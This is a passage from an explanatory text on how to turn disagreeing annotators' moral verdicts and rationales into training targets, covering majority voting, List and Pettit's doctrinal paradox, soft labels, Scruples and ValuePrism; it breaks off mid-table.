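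In ideal circumstances, people would share the facts, be free of bias and poor reasoning, and perhaps have reflected on their views systematically. A disagreement that persists after people agree on the facts can therefore be *fundamental*, meaning that no further information would settle it, without being radical. Two annotators might still come to agree if one of them noticed their own prejudice.

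How much disagreement is radical remains unsettled. Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, often attribute disagreement to ignorance of non-moral facts or to distortions such as self-interest. *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* (Smyth, 2019) criticises the appeal to ignorance. There is also some empirical evidence against it. The encyclopedia describes a 1954 study by Richard Brandt, who found differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi and white Americans that he thought factual beliefs couldn't explain.

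John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich later drew on research into a "culture of honor" in the American South that permits harsh responses to minor insults. They tentatively conclude that ignorance of the facts can't reasonably explain the difference from the North. Critics reply that the people concerned might change their views after enough reflection. According to the encyclopedia, confident estimates may be premature until philosophers settle what counts as a shortcoming. They disagree, for example, about whether emotion distorts moral judgment or sometimes improves it.

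Someone building a dataset can ask a narrower question, which is whether two annotators would still disagree if the case stated the missing fact. Let $v_i(x,f)$ be the verdict that annotator $i$ gives on case $x$ when the case also states fact $f$. If annotators $i$ and $j$ disagree on $x$ as written, but

$$v_i(x,f) = v_j(x,f)$$

for every realistic $f$, then their disagreement is factual. If they accept the same $f$ and their verdicts still differ however much more detail the case gives, their disagreement on that version is fundamental.

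The two annotators made different assumptions about what the employer knew, so a researcher can replace the original case with two versions, one in which the employer believes the claims and one in which the employer knows they are padded and doesn't mind. If the annotators differed only about this fact, they should agree on each version. Each version then has a single target, and the model can learn that the employer's knowledge matters.

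The same approach only partly works for Groups A and C. If the researcher specifies that someone has already had a frank talk with the friend, Group C may agree with Group A. If nobody has, the groups still disagree however much detail the researcher adds. The researcher then has to decide whose judgment the model should learn, or find a way to represent both.

Adding facts also takes work because somebody usually has to collect new verdicts for every version, and ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 versions. It makes sense to start with the facts that annotators mention in their rationales.

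Even then, a model may not use the facts it gets. When Park and colleagues removed the image, the models' verdicts rarely changed, even where a checker had judged that the models' rationales depended on the image. Users will also keep asking about cases with missing facts, and a model trained only on complete cases may fill the gaps without saying so. Rao and colleagues mention an earlier system, ClarifyDelphi, that asks questions to draw out the context of a moral judgment. In the expense case, a useful question would be whether anyone has spoken to the friend.

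## Training on the majority verdict

When annotators still disagree after the case has stated the facts, the simplest way to get a single target is to take the most common verdict as the majority label and discard the others. The researcher either discards all the rationales too or keeps one from the winning side and puts it in the target next to the verdict.

Most annotation still relies on this kind of consensus, according to *Are You the A-hole?* (2026), which criticises r/AmITheAsshole for closing the vote after a set time and counting only the winning verdict. To train their classifier, Rao and colleagues had three crowdworkers rate each context and used the majority rating as its label. Their validation and test sets included only contexts on which all three agreed, which makes the test labels more reliable but means they can't show how well the classifier handles contexts that divide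 people.

### A verdict with an accidental reason

In the expense case, the vote is six to four, so the target is "acceptable". If the researcher picks one rationale at random from the majority, it is equally likely to come from Group A ("Honesty requires disclosure, whoever gains or loses") or Group B ("It would be wrong to report her if nobody were hurt"). Either way, seven of the ten annotators gave a different reason.

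The choice doesn't affect the verdict on this case, but it could affect the next one. In the travel-budget version, where nobody is hurt, a model that had learned Group A's principle would agree with the three who approve, and one that had learned Group B's would agree with the seven who don't. The original vote gives the researcher no reason to prefer Group B. Over thousands of cases, random picks would also mix the two principles, so losses would be irrelevant in some targets and decisive in others.

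Dropping the rationales avoids this problem, but the model must then infer a principle from verdicts alone, and both principles fit this verdict equally well.

### Voting on the reasons as well

The annotators could also vote on the reasons. In the expense case, if we count only written reasons, three of the ten annotators cite honesty as a reason to tell the employer and three cite harm to colleagues. A majority approves, but no reason for approving has a majority. Counting tags would put honesty first with five mentions, but only because it combines Groups A and C.

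Asking all the annotators about the same premises might work better. Suppose a man tells his sister that he will help her move house, then goes fishing instead. Three annotators agree that this was wrong if and only if he made a promise and promises of this kind are binding.

| Annotator | Was a promise made? | Do promises of this kind bind? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
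| 2 | Yes | No | Not wrong |
| 3 | No | Yes | Not wrong |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Not wrong |

Each annotator's judgments are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that the premises entail. The training target would read: "He made a promise. Promises of this kind bind. What he did was not wrong." Training on that text makes the model more likely to output "not wrong" after those two premises, so it learns that breaking a binding promise can be fine, which none of the three annotators believes.

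Legal scholars call this pattern the *doctrinal paradox* because they noticed it in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe three judges who must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant breached it, and who vote just as these annotators do. The paper also describes three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each employee would agree if the danger were serious, the device effective and the loss bearable. A majority accepts each condition, which together would justify the purchase, but all three employees vote against it because each rejects a different condition.

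### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge two independent statements, $P$ and $Q$, together with "both are true" ($P \land Q$) and its negation. It assumes that each person's own judgments are rational, and sets three conditions on the procedure that combines them:

- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of rational judgments.
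- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the result for a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The group's judgments must also be rational, meaning complete (for each statement, the group accepts it or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts). No procedure can satisfy all of these requirements.

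The promise case proves this for three people. Let $P$ be "a promise was made" and $Q$ be "promises of this kind bind". Two of the three annotators accept $P$, two accept $Q$, and two accept $\neg(P \land Q)$, meaning that $P$ and $Q$ aren't both true. Anonymity and systematicity require the same result for statements with equal support, so the group accepts all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it hasn't accepted $\neg(P \land Q)$, so completeness requires it to accept $P \land Q$. But that entails $P$, which it did not accept. List and Pettit construct similar votes for groups of other sizes.

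The theorem doesn't establish how often real annotators vote like this. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, cite it as a warning for developers who train models on people's judgments, though they think research on voting also offers ways to prevent such contradictions. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, adds that the trained model's behavior is what counts in the end. A few contradictory targets among thousands may do little harm, but if they are common, the model could learn that verdicts needn't follow from reasons.

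### Ways out and what they cost

Researchers can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the conditions. The two usual solutions are to vote only on the premises or only on the verdict.

| Procedure | Target in the promise case | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on everything | "He made a promise. Promises of this kind bind. Not wrong." | The target contradicts itself. |
| Vote on the premises, then derive the verdict | "He made a promise. Promises of this kind bind. Wrong." | Two of the three annotators reject the verdict. |
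| Vote on the verdict only | "Not wrong." | The target has no reason. |
| Vote on the verdict, then add one winner's reason | "He made no promise. Not wrong." | Two of the three annotators reject the reason. |

Premise-based voting teaches the model a valid argument, but it treats the premises differently from the conclusion, which gives up systematicity. It also takes more work, because somebody has to break each case into premises and ask annotators about each one. The annotators have to accept that breakdown, and List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which statements are premises. An annotator who feels sure that going fishing was fine may therefore conclude that the promise wasn't binding. If Haidt is right that verdicts usually come before reasons, many annotators will reason from the verdict to the premises in this way.

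Conclusion-based voting is cheaper and gives most annotators the verdict they voted for. But the researcher can't safely add a reason afterwards, because the winning side's only reasons are that he made no promise and that such promises don't bind, and a majority of all annotators rejects each one.

Researchers could instead accept a statement only if it wins a supermajority. For $k$ statements, List and Pettit report that a threshold above $(k-1)/k$ guarantees consistency. The promise case has three statements (the two premises and their conjunction), so each would need more than two thirds of the votes. With three annotators, that means a unanimous vote, which none of the statements gets, so the case drops out of the data. Researchers could also let one expert decide every question. The targets would then be as consistent as the expert's judgments, but they would no longer represent the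 group.

### What a vote removes

Despite these problems, a vote is a good way to remove slips. An annotator may click the wrong button, or misread the expense case and think the friend is doing the reporting. If the others read it correctly, they will outvote that annotator.

The *Condorcet jury theorem*, which *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) restates, gives the size of the effect. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, and $n$ annotators each find it independently with probability $p$. For odd $n$, the majority is right with probability

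$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of nine about 98%. As long as each annotator is right more than half the time, adding more annotators brings the majority's accuracy closer to 100%.

The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, but forum commenters can read each other before they vote, and *Are You the A-hole?* complains of a "hivemind". A badly worded case can also mislead most annotators in the same way. Then $p$ falls below 0.5, and more votes make the result worse. In a close vote, a single slip can change the outcome, as one wrong click in Group A would turn six to four into a tie.

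The benefit also depends on having few possible answers. When there are many, votes scatter and rarely form a majority, as *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* explains for medical diagnosis. Votes on free-text rationales scatter in the same way, so a procedure that works well on verdicts may do little for the reasons behind them.

Majority voting is also fair in a specific sense. For a choice between two options, it is the only procedure that meets a short list of minimal conditions, such as giving every vote equal weight and favouring neither option in advance. Kenneth May proved this in 1952, and List and Pettit cite his theorem in a companion paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*. The theorem is a good argument for a vote on one yes-or-no question, but it doesn't extend to several connected questions, where the doctrinal paradox arises.

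### Telling errors from real disagreement

A researcher can't tell from a six-to-four split whether the four people were careless or meant what they said. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) distinguished the two cases by asking annotators to check their own work. Their language-inference dataset, VariErr, is one of the two datasets whose explanations Hong and colleagues sorted by kind of reasoning.

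Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 items and write a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose, which produced 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations. At least a month later, the same annotators read all the pairs for each item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it judged that their own explanation made sense.

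In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "true", one answered "false", and two said it could be either, since the premise doesn't include a maximum price. In a second round, the first two reread their own explanations and rejected them. A vote after the first round would have given the same result.

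| | All pairs | Pairs their own author upheld | Pairs at least two of the other three upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,933 | 1,712 (88.6%) | 1,601 (82.8%) |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Chance-corrected agreement | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Of the 878 different labels across the items, 129 (about 15%) were errors. Removing them raised agreement, but the items still averaged 1.5 labels that somebody defended. The researchers deliberately drew the items from a set that had divided earlier annotators, so neither figure is typical of ordinary data.

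They also tested whether unpopular labels are usually wrong, by ranking labels according to how few annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 top-ranked labels, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection. At least one annotator still upheld each of the other 58, so discarding all 100 would have removed more real disagreement than error. Ranking the same labels by the votes of 100 crowdworkers per item did worse, with only 35 errors in the top 100. GPT-4, which read the explanations, did slightly better than the four annotators' votes, with 46.

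In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data to see when a single label is defensible. They propose that a single label is defensible if most of the variation comes from the items, because everyone then finds the same items hard. If the variation comes from stable differences between annotators, a single label misrepresents them. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher on items they classed as ambiguous, partly because they used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguity. But annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on those items, so a majority vote would most often count labels as mistakes where annotators tended to stand by them.

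Chew and colleagues conclude that individual differences explain VariErr better than a single truth does, but the evidence is fairly mixed. In their model of who accepted whose explanations, the four judges' strictness had a variance of 1.16, not much more than the 0.94 for differences between items. Particular pairs of annotators also tended to accept each other's explanations (0.23), but the researchers acknowledge that such pairs might share a bad habit rather than a legitimate interpretation.

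The same check would be useful for moral annotations, but the results would be harder to interpret. If someone in Group C withdrew their verdict after reading about the lost bonuses, they might be correcting a slip, having overlooked the colleagues the first time, or the other annotators might have persuaded them.

### When to use majority labels

Majority labels make sense when a question has one answer and most people can find it. Examples include whether the friend's receipts match her claims and whether an annotator's comment approves or disapproves of the act. Majority labels also suit cases where nearly everyone agrees and the model only has to give a verdict. If a system needs a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to remove a post, May's theorem supports using a majority vote even when people disagree deeply.

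The expense case doesn't fit any of these descriptions if the model has to explain its judgment or judge variations of the case. A sensible rule would be to show annotators in the minority their answers again before discarding those answers. If the annotators withdraw them, the majority vote was removing errors, but if they stand by them, it was favoring some annotators' judgments over others'.

### Delphi and its critics

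*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, the best-known attempt to train a model on single moral verdicts. Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, held 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations from existing datasets, including *Social Chemistry 101* and part of ETHICS. The researchers kept the crowdworkers' judgments unchanged. Many of the verdicts were therefore not majority verdicts, since each rule in *Social Chemistry 101* came from one worker.

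Delphi's developers described it as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it reports how people judge and doesn't claim to say what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that they had confused describing moral judgments with making them. A description of people's morals should include their conflicting judgments, but Delphi was built to judge, and conflicting judgments can't all guide the same action. The objection seems right for divided cases. An accurate description of the ten annotators would include both the six who approve and the four who don't, but the label "acceptable" leaves out the four.

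Researchers who study disagreement have largely stopped relying on single verdicts. Some train on the share of annotators behind each verdict, and others, like Sorensen and colleagues with ValuePrism, list the considerations on both sides. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) train a separate version of a model on each annotator's labels and explanations, and treat the other annotators' answers as valid alternatives.

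## Training on the distribution of verdicts

In the expense case, six annotators approved and four disapproved, but a majority label records only "acceptable". A *soft label* records the share of annotators who gave each verdict, here 0.6 for "acceptable" and 0.4 for "unacceptable", and the researcher trains the model to assign those probabilities to the verdicts.

### The loss against a soft label

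Let $p_k$ be the share of annotators who gave verdict $k$, and $q_k$ the probability that the model gives it. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k.$$

With a majority label, one share is 1 and the others are 0, so this becomes the ordinary loss on a single-token target. In the expense case, if $q$ is the model's probability of "acceptable", the loss against the soft label is

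$$L(q) = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q).$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where $0.6/q = 0.4/(1-q)$, so $q = 0.6$.

| Model's probability of "acceptable" | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.848 |

The loss computed against the majority label keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that verdict, even though four of the ten annotators disagreed. If the soft label is used instead, the loss starts to rise once the model gives the majority verdict a probability above 0.6.

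The same holds for any number of verdicts, because the cross-entropy is the entropy of the annotators' shares plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those shares. Training can't change the entropy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the probabilities match the shares. In practice a model only comes close to matching them, since it has to fit thousands of cases with the same parameters.

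### One example per annotator

A researcher can also put the expense case into the training data ten times, once with each annotator's verdict. The losses then add up to $-6\log q - 4\log(1-q)$, which is ten times the soft-label loss, so the best value of $q$ is again 0.6.

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove a similar result for a third procedure, which draws one verdict at random for each case at the start of every pass through the data. Averaged over the draws, the loss equals the soft-label loss. Individual draws add noise because each pushes the model all the way towards one verdict, and the noise is greatest on the cases that divide people most. In their test on photographs that people had sorted into ten categories, the loss measured against the share of annotators who chose each category was almost the same for random draws (0.505) and soft labels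 (0.510), but higher for majority labels (0.728).

All this assumes that every case has the same number of annotations. If one forum thread has 1,000 comments and another has ten, training on each comment as a separate example gives the first thread 100 times the influence on the model, while training on one soft label per thread gives both the same influence.

### What the split leaves out

We can measure what a soft label keeps with *entropy*, which is how uncertain we would be about the answer of an annotator picked at random:

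$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A unanimous answer has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit.

| What the researcher keeps | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | 0 bits |
| Every verdict | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.971 bits |
| Every verdict and its reason | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.971 bits |

The missing bit of information is the reason behind each verdict. It is exactly 1 bit because the approvers divide evenly between Groups A and B, and the disapprovers between Groups C and D, so each verdict leaves two equally likely reasons. Chen and colleagues make the general point that labels show what annotators choose but not why.

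The entropy would be the same if Groups A and B differed only in their wording, because it measures variety and not importance. Their difference matters here because the two groups give different verdicts when nobody is hurt. Suppose ten annotators at a second firm also split six to four, but all six approvers reason like Group A.

| Annotators | Share approving, as written | Share approving if nobody is hurt |
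|---|---|---|
| First firm: three like Group A, three like Group B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second firm: six like Group A | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both firms give the case the same soft label, so a model trained on either firm's labels makes the same prediction when nobody is hurt. If it predicts 0.45, it is off by 15 points for both firms, and any prediction that is more accurate for one firm is less accurate for the other.

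Collecting verdicts on the new version would solve this particular problem. A model could learn from soft labels alone that harm matters if it had enough pairs of cases that differ in who gets hurt. But the researcher would need such pairs for every fact that might matter, even though Group B had already written the condition down.

Soft labels can also hide how many annotators changed their minds. If nobody is hurt and the friend has already had a frank talk, the vote goes from 6–4 to 5–5. The share moves by only 0.1, although half of the annotators have switched sides.

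### How many annotators a soft label needs

The share in a soft label is only an estimate of the share in the population the annotators come from. If the true share is $p$ and the $n$ annotators are a random sample, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If 60% of the public would give a particular verdict, the share who give it in a random sample of annotators has a standard error of about 0.28 with 3 annotators, 0.15 with 10 and 0.07 with 50. Crowdworkers and forum users aren't a random sample of the public, so the real error is probably larger.

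With three annotators, the share who approve can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If 60% of the population approves, three annotators will all agree 28% of the time, which makes a divided case look settled. A majority of the three will disapprove 35% of the time.

Moral datasets commonly use three annotators, which is enough for some purposes. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), three annotators checked which kind of moral concern each of 229 acts involved. They agreed closely (0.895 after correcting for chance), so a vote among them was a reasonable check. But three verdicts are too few to measure how divided people are about a single case.

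A model trained on many such cases can do better than any one of its labels, because the errors go in both directions and partly cancel. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured this effect on 3,113 language-inference items, each labelled by 100 people. He trained models on soft labels built from 3 to 100 of each item's labels, then calculated how much of the full improvement over majority labels each model achieved.

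| Annotators per item | Improvement in matching the shares | Improvement in ranking items by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The match depends mostly on the largest share, which a few annotators can estimate fairly well. Ranking the items also depends on the smaller shares. The pattern was similar on a dataset about unsafe chatbot conversations, where three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in the match and 62% of the improvement in ranking. A moral dataset with three verdicts per case may therefore make a model less overconfident on average, but leave it much worse at telling which cases divide people.

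Kohli also tested *label smoothing*, which takes a fixed amount of probability from the majority label on every item and spreads it over all the labels. This needs no extra data. Smoothing improved the match but not the ranking. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.64 for soft labels, because a model can't learn which items are disputed if every target is equally uncertain.

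When each item has few votes, random draws may work better than a soft label. With five votes per photograph, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's models had a loss of 0.560 when trained on random draws and 0.586 when trained on soft labels. The advantage tended to be larger where the votes gave a poor estimate of the full split. But Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained only five models per method, so the evidence is weak.

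None of this settles how to spend a fixed budget. Kohli kept the items the same, so his results don't show whether 3,000 verdicts are more useful as three on each of 1,000 items or thirty on each of 100. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work in which more items can be better if the budget is large enough, but only under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons.

### Scruples

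Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) applied this approach to moral judgments in *Scruples*. They collected 32,766 anecdotes from r/AmITheAsshole with 626,714 verdicts from commenters, a median of eight per anecdote. Commenters could blame the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. The model's task was to predict the share of commenters who gave each of these five verdicts.

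Lourie and colleagues noticed that when a model gives "the author is wrong" a probability of 0.5, it may be confidently predicting that half of the commenters would say so, or it may be uncertain whether all or none of them would. To separate the two cases, they had the model output a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each verdict. These numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes how plausible each possible split of the commenters is. With two verdicts, (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give an average share of 0.5, but (1, 1) makes every split equally plausible, while (50, 50) makes a nearly even split almost certain.

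If $n_k$ of an anecdote's $N$ commenters gave verdict $k$, the loss is, apart from a constant,

$$L = -\log\left[\frac{\Gamma(A)}{\Gamma(N+A)}\prod_k \frac{\Gamma(n_k+\alpha_k)}{\Gamma(\alpha_k)}\right], \qquad A=\sum_k \alpha_k,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The loss is low when the range of shares makes the observed votes likely.

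Lourie and colleagues also estimated the lowest loss any model could achieve. Even a model that knew the true shares would have a loss above zero, because the commenters disagree. The researchers estimated which true shares were plausible given each anecdote's votes, then averaged such a model's loss over those possibilities. This gave 0.742 on the test anecdotes. Their best model's loss was 1.030, and giving all five verdicts equal probability results in a loss of 1.609.

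Controlled comparisons of soft and majority labels on moral data seem to be rare, but *Scruples* includes one. Lourie and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on different targets built from the same votes. They repeated the test on pairs of actions, using votes from five crowdworkers per pair on which action was less ethical. The table gives the loss on development data (lower is better).

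| Training target | Anecdotes, BERT | Anecdotes, RoBERTa | Action pairs, BERT | Action pairs, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.081 | 1.043 | 0.604 | 0.578 |
| Soft label | 1.053 | 1.027 | 0.594 | 0.570 |
| One example per verdict | 1.074 | 1.045 | 0.598 | 0.570 |
| Vote counts with the Dirichlet loss | 1.059 | 1.027 | 0.595 | 0.570 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

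Models trained on soft labels beat those trained on majority labels every time, but they closed only 5% to 10% of the gap between the majority-label models and the estimated best possible performance. Lourie and colleagues suspect that the models mainly struggled to understand long, complicated stories, which a better training target can't fix.

Treating each verdict as a separate example worked less well than soft labels on the anecdotes, probably because some threads had thousands more comments than others. On the action pairs, the two methods are mathematically equivalent, so BERT's difference of 0.004 between them must come from chance or tuning. Soft labels beat majority labels there by only about twice that amount.

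Newer work on moral data has tested whether models can learn from divided verdicts. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) finetuned language models on the decisions of 132 people, who had each judged 40 choices between patients who needed a kidney. The models became up to 20% better at predicting people's decisions. They also began to answer that they couldn't decide in a substantial fraction of cases, as people do. None had done this before finetuning. They still got many cases wrong, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training target.

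In other fields, soft labels have often improved the predicted shares far more than the accuracy. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports nearly equal accuracy for majority labels (0.731) and soft labels (0.736), but soft labels cut the KL divergence between the predictions and the listeners' votes from 1.223 to 0.510. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that such scores measure whether a model matches the spread of human answers, not whether it makes good decisions. The objection applies to moral verdicts too, since a correct probability of 0.6 doesn't settle whether to tell the employer.

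### The 2025 shared task

Learning With Disagreements is a series of public competitions in which teams predict how annotators will disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference but no moral judgments. The fifteen teams that entered could predict the soft label for each item, each annotator's own answer, or both.

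Earlier work had found that cross-entropy behaves oddly as a score, so the organisers replaced it with simpler distances. For irony they used the *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the errors in the predicted shares. A prediction of 0.7 and 0.3 for a true split of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.2. For ratings on a scale they used the *Wasserstein distance*, which also counts how far apart two ratings are, so mistaking a 5 for a 6 is a smaller error than mistaking a 1 for a 6.

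The best irony score was 0.422, so the predicted share was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Always predicting the most common split scored 0.518. Some of the remaining error comes from the labels, because each post had only about five annotators. If the true share is 0.6, a prediction of exactly 0.6 would still differ from the share among five random annotators by about 17 points on average.

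The top three teams all predicted each annotator's answer and then combined the answers into a soft label. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, for example, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), who came second, showed a language model examples of one annotator's past answers and asked how that person would judge a new item. This approach may not work as well for new annotators, since every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data.

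Written explanations also improved predictions. Two of the datasets included explanations from the annotators, and the top three teams on those datasets all used them. Another team tied for first place on the language-inference soft labels by having a model write 128 explanations for each item and measuring how much they differed in meaning. A researcher who wants to predict only the share of annotators who gave each verdict may still have a reason to collect explanations.

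### Reasoning before the verdict

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which could help them consider different points of view or make them settle on one. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answer probabilities of seven reasoning models before and after they reasoned about language-inference items with 100 human labels each. In nearly every test, reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the share of human labels each answer received.

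The researchers then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written, to separate the effect of the text from that of the model reading it. The text accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy, meaning how often the top answer was right, but only 9% to 22% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched the human shares. Which model was reading the text accounted for another 68% to 83% of the variation in how closely they matched.

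Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, reached a less favourable result on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason by rewarding answers that a program could check. On items where people clearly disagreed, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of the comparisons. Asking the chat models to reason step by step helped them in 70%.

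The two findings are compatible because Chen, Hu and colleagues compared the same model before and after it reasoned, while Ni and colleagues compared models with different training. Neither team used moral cases, but the expense case suggests why reasoning first could be a problem. A model that has just written Group A's rationale will almost certainly conclude "acceptable", and one that has written Group D's will conclude "unacceptable". Neither answer alone shows that the annotators split six to four. To recover the split, the model would have to write many rationales, with each group's reason appearing as often as annotators gave it.

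## Training on sets of values for and against an action

A researcher can train a model to list the considerations on both sides of a case without giving a verdict, instead of having it write many rationales and counting them. In this list, called a *rationale set*, each consideration has a valence (for or against the action) and a short explanation. A set for the expense case might contain honesty, the colleagues' lost bonuses and loyalty to a friend.

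The best-known dataset of this kind is ValuePrism, which Sorensen and colleagues built in 2023 and used to train a model called Kaleido. (A newer benchmark of clinical dilemmas, from *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), has the same name but is unrelated.)

### How the researchers built ValuePrism

Sorensen and colleagues drew their situations from 1.3 million that people had typed into a public demo of Delphi. They used Flan-T5, an open language model, to remove entries that weren't actions or had nothing to do with morality. Many of the remaining entries were toxic or sexually explicit, so the researchers took 95% of their final 31,000 situations from the milder ones.

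Visitors to a moral-judgment demo often try to trick it, and this shows in the situations they submit. The largest cluster has 732 versions of stealing bread to relieve hunger, and other large clusters are about trolley problems and killing bears. These leave a smaller share of the data for cases like padded expenses.

The researchers then gave each situation to GPT-4 and asked for "any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold", even opposing ones, along with rights and duties. GPT-4 explained each consideration in one to three sentences and labelled its valence. For "robbing for eating", it listed survival and the right to food as supporting the action, and justice and the right to property as opposing it.

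| Type | Total | Distinct | Average per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 3.15 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 1.58 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 2.31 |

The dataset contains about 218,000 considerations and cost $1,044. Sorensen and colleagues thought hiring crowdworkers to write one this size would be too expensive. Their impression was that the lists they wrote themselves were more accurate than GPT-4's but covered less.

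GPT-4 wrote these rationales, not annotators defending a verdict, and many are hypothetical. For example, the explanation of honesty in the white-lie case begins "If you value honesty" and then describes what such a person might think. Group A's rationale is evidence of how three people defend their verdict, while GPT-4's is only evidence of what the model treats as a plausible defence.

GPT-4 may also express a narrower range of views than people do. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, reports that alignment training makes the values they express more uniform. Asking explicitly for opposing values probably offsets some of this, but it can't recover views that the model rarely produces.

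### What the human checks found

Three crowdworkers checked the considerations for each of 3,000 situations, about a tenth of the dataset. All three rated 91% of the considerations as good and accepted 87% of the valences. A consideration counted as good if it was relevant, made sense and was something another person could reasonably think, even if the crowdworker disagreed with it. This standard is lenient but sensible for a list of possible reasons.

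However, the crowdworkers hardly agreed on which considerations were bad. Individually, they approved 97% of them. All three approved about 91%, the share expected if each had rejected 3% at random ($0.97^3$). Their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.04, though Sorensen and colleagues point out that this measure tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same. Even so, the check gives a rough error rate but doesn't reliably identify the errors.

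The crowdworkers could also tick a box and write in anything missing, which they did 0.35% of the time. But a second study asked people directly whether the list left out a perspective they had, and they said yes 30% of the time. Many of them didn't say what the perspective was, or gave one that didn't fit the categories of values, rights and duties, such as "do what is correct". The true rate of omissions is probably between the two figures, and the first is low partly because the box was easy to skip.

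In the second study, Sorensen and colleagues examined whose values ValuePrism represents. They recruited 613 participants from varied backgrounds and covered 100 situations. On average, participants personally agreed with 81% of the considerations. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant differences by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion or education.

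The tests comparing groups are weak evidence that the dataset represents everyone equally. All the participants lived in the United States, and some groups were tiny, such as the three Hindus and two Muslims. The tests also compared average agreement, so they could miss differences in which considerations each group accepted.

| Situation | Consideration | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
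|---|---|---|---|
| Giving people things for free | It may undermine personal responsibility. | 4 of 16 | 8 of 9 |
| Sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851 | There is a duty to protect life. | 16 of 17 | 7 of 17 |

The researchers chose these examples for their large gaps, so chance may explain part of the difference. But the two gaps are in opposite directions, so they would partly cancel in an average.

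Sorensen and colleagues also checked coverage by searching ValuePrism for 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and found matches for all but one. This shows that ValuePrism covers the declaration, but not that it covers the world's moral views. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) mentions the criticism that the declaration favours Western liberal values.

### Kaleido's four tasks

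Sorensen and colleagues finetuned Flan-T5 on ValuePrism to make Kaleido, in five sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. They split each GPT-4 list into separate training examples for four tasks. The table shows possible examples for the expense case.

| Task | Input | Target |
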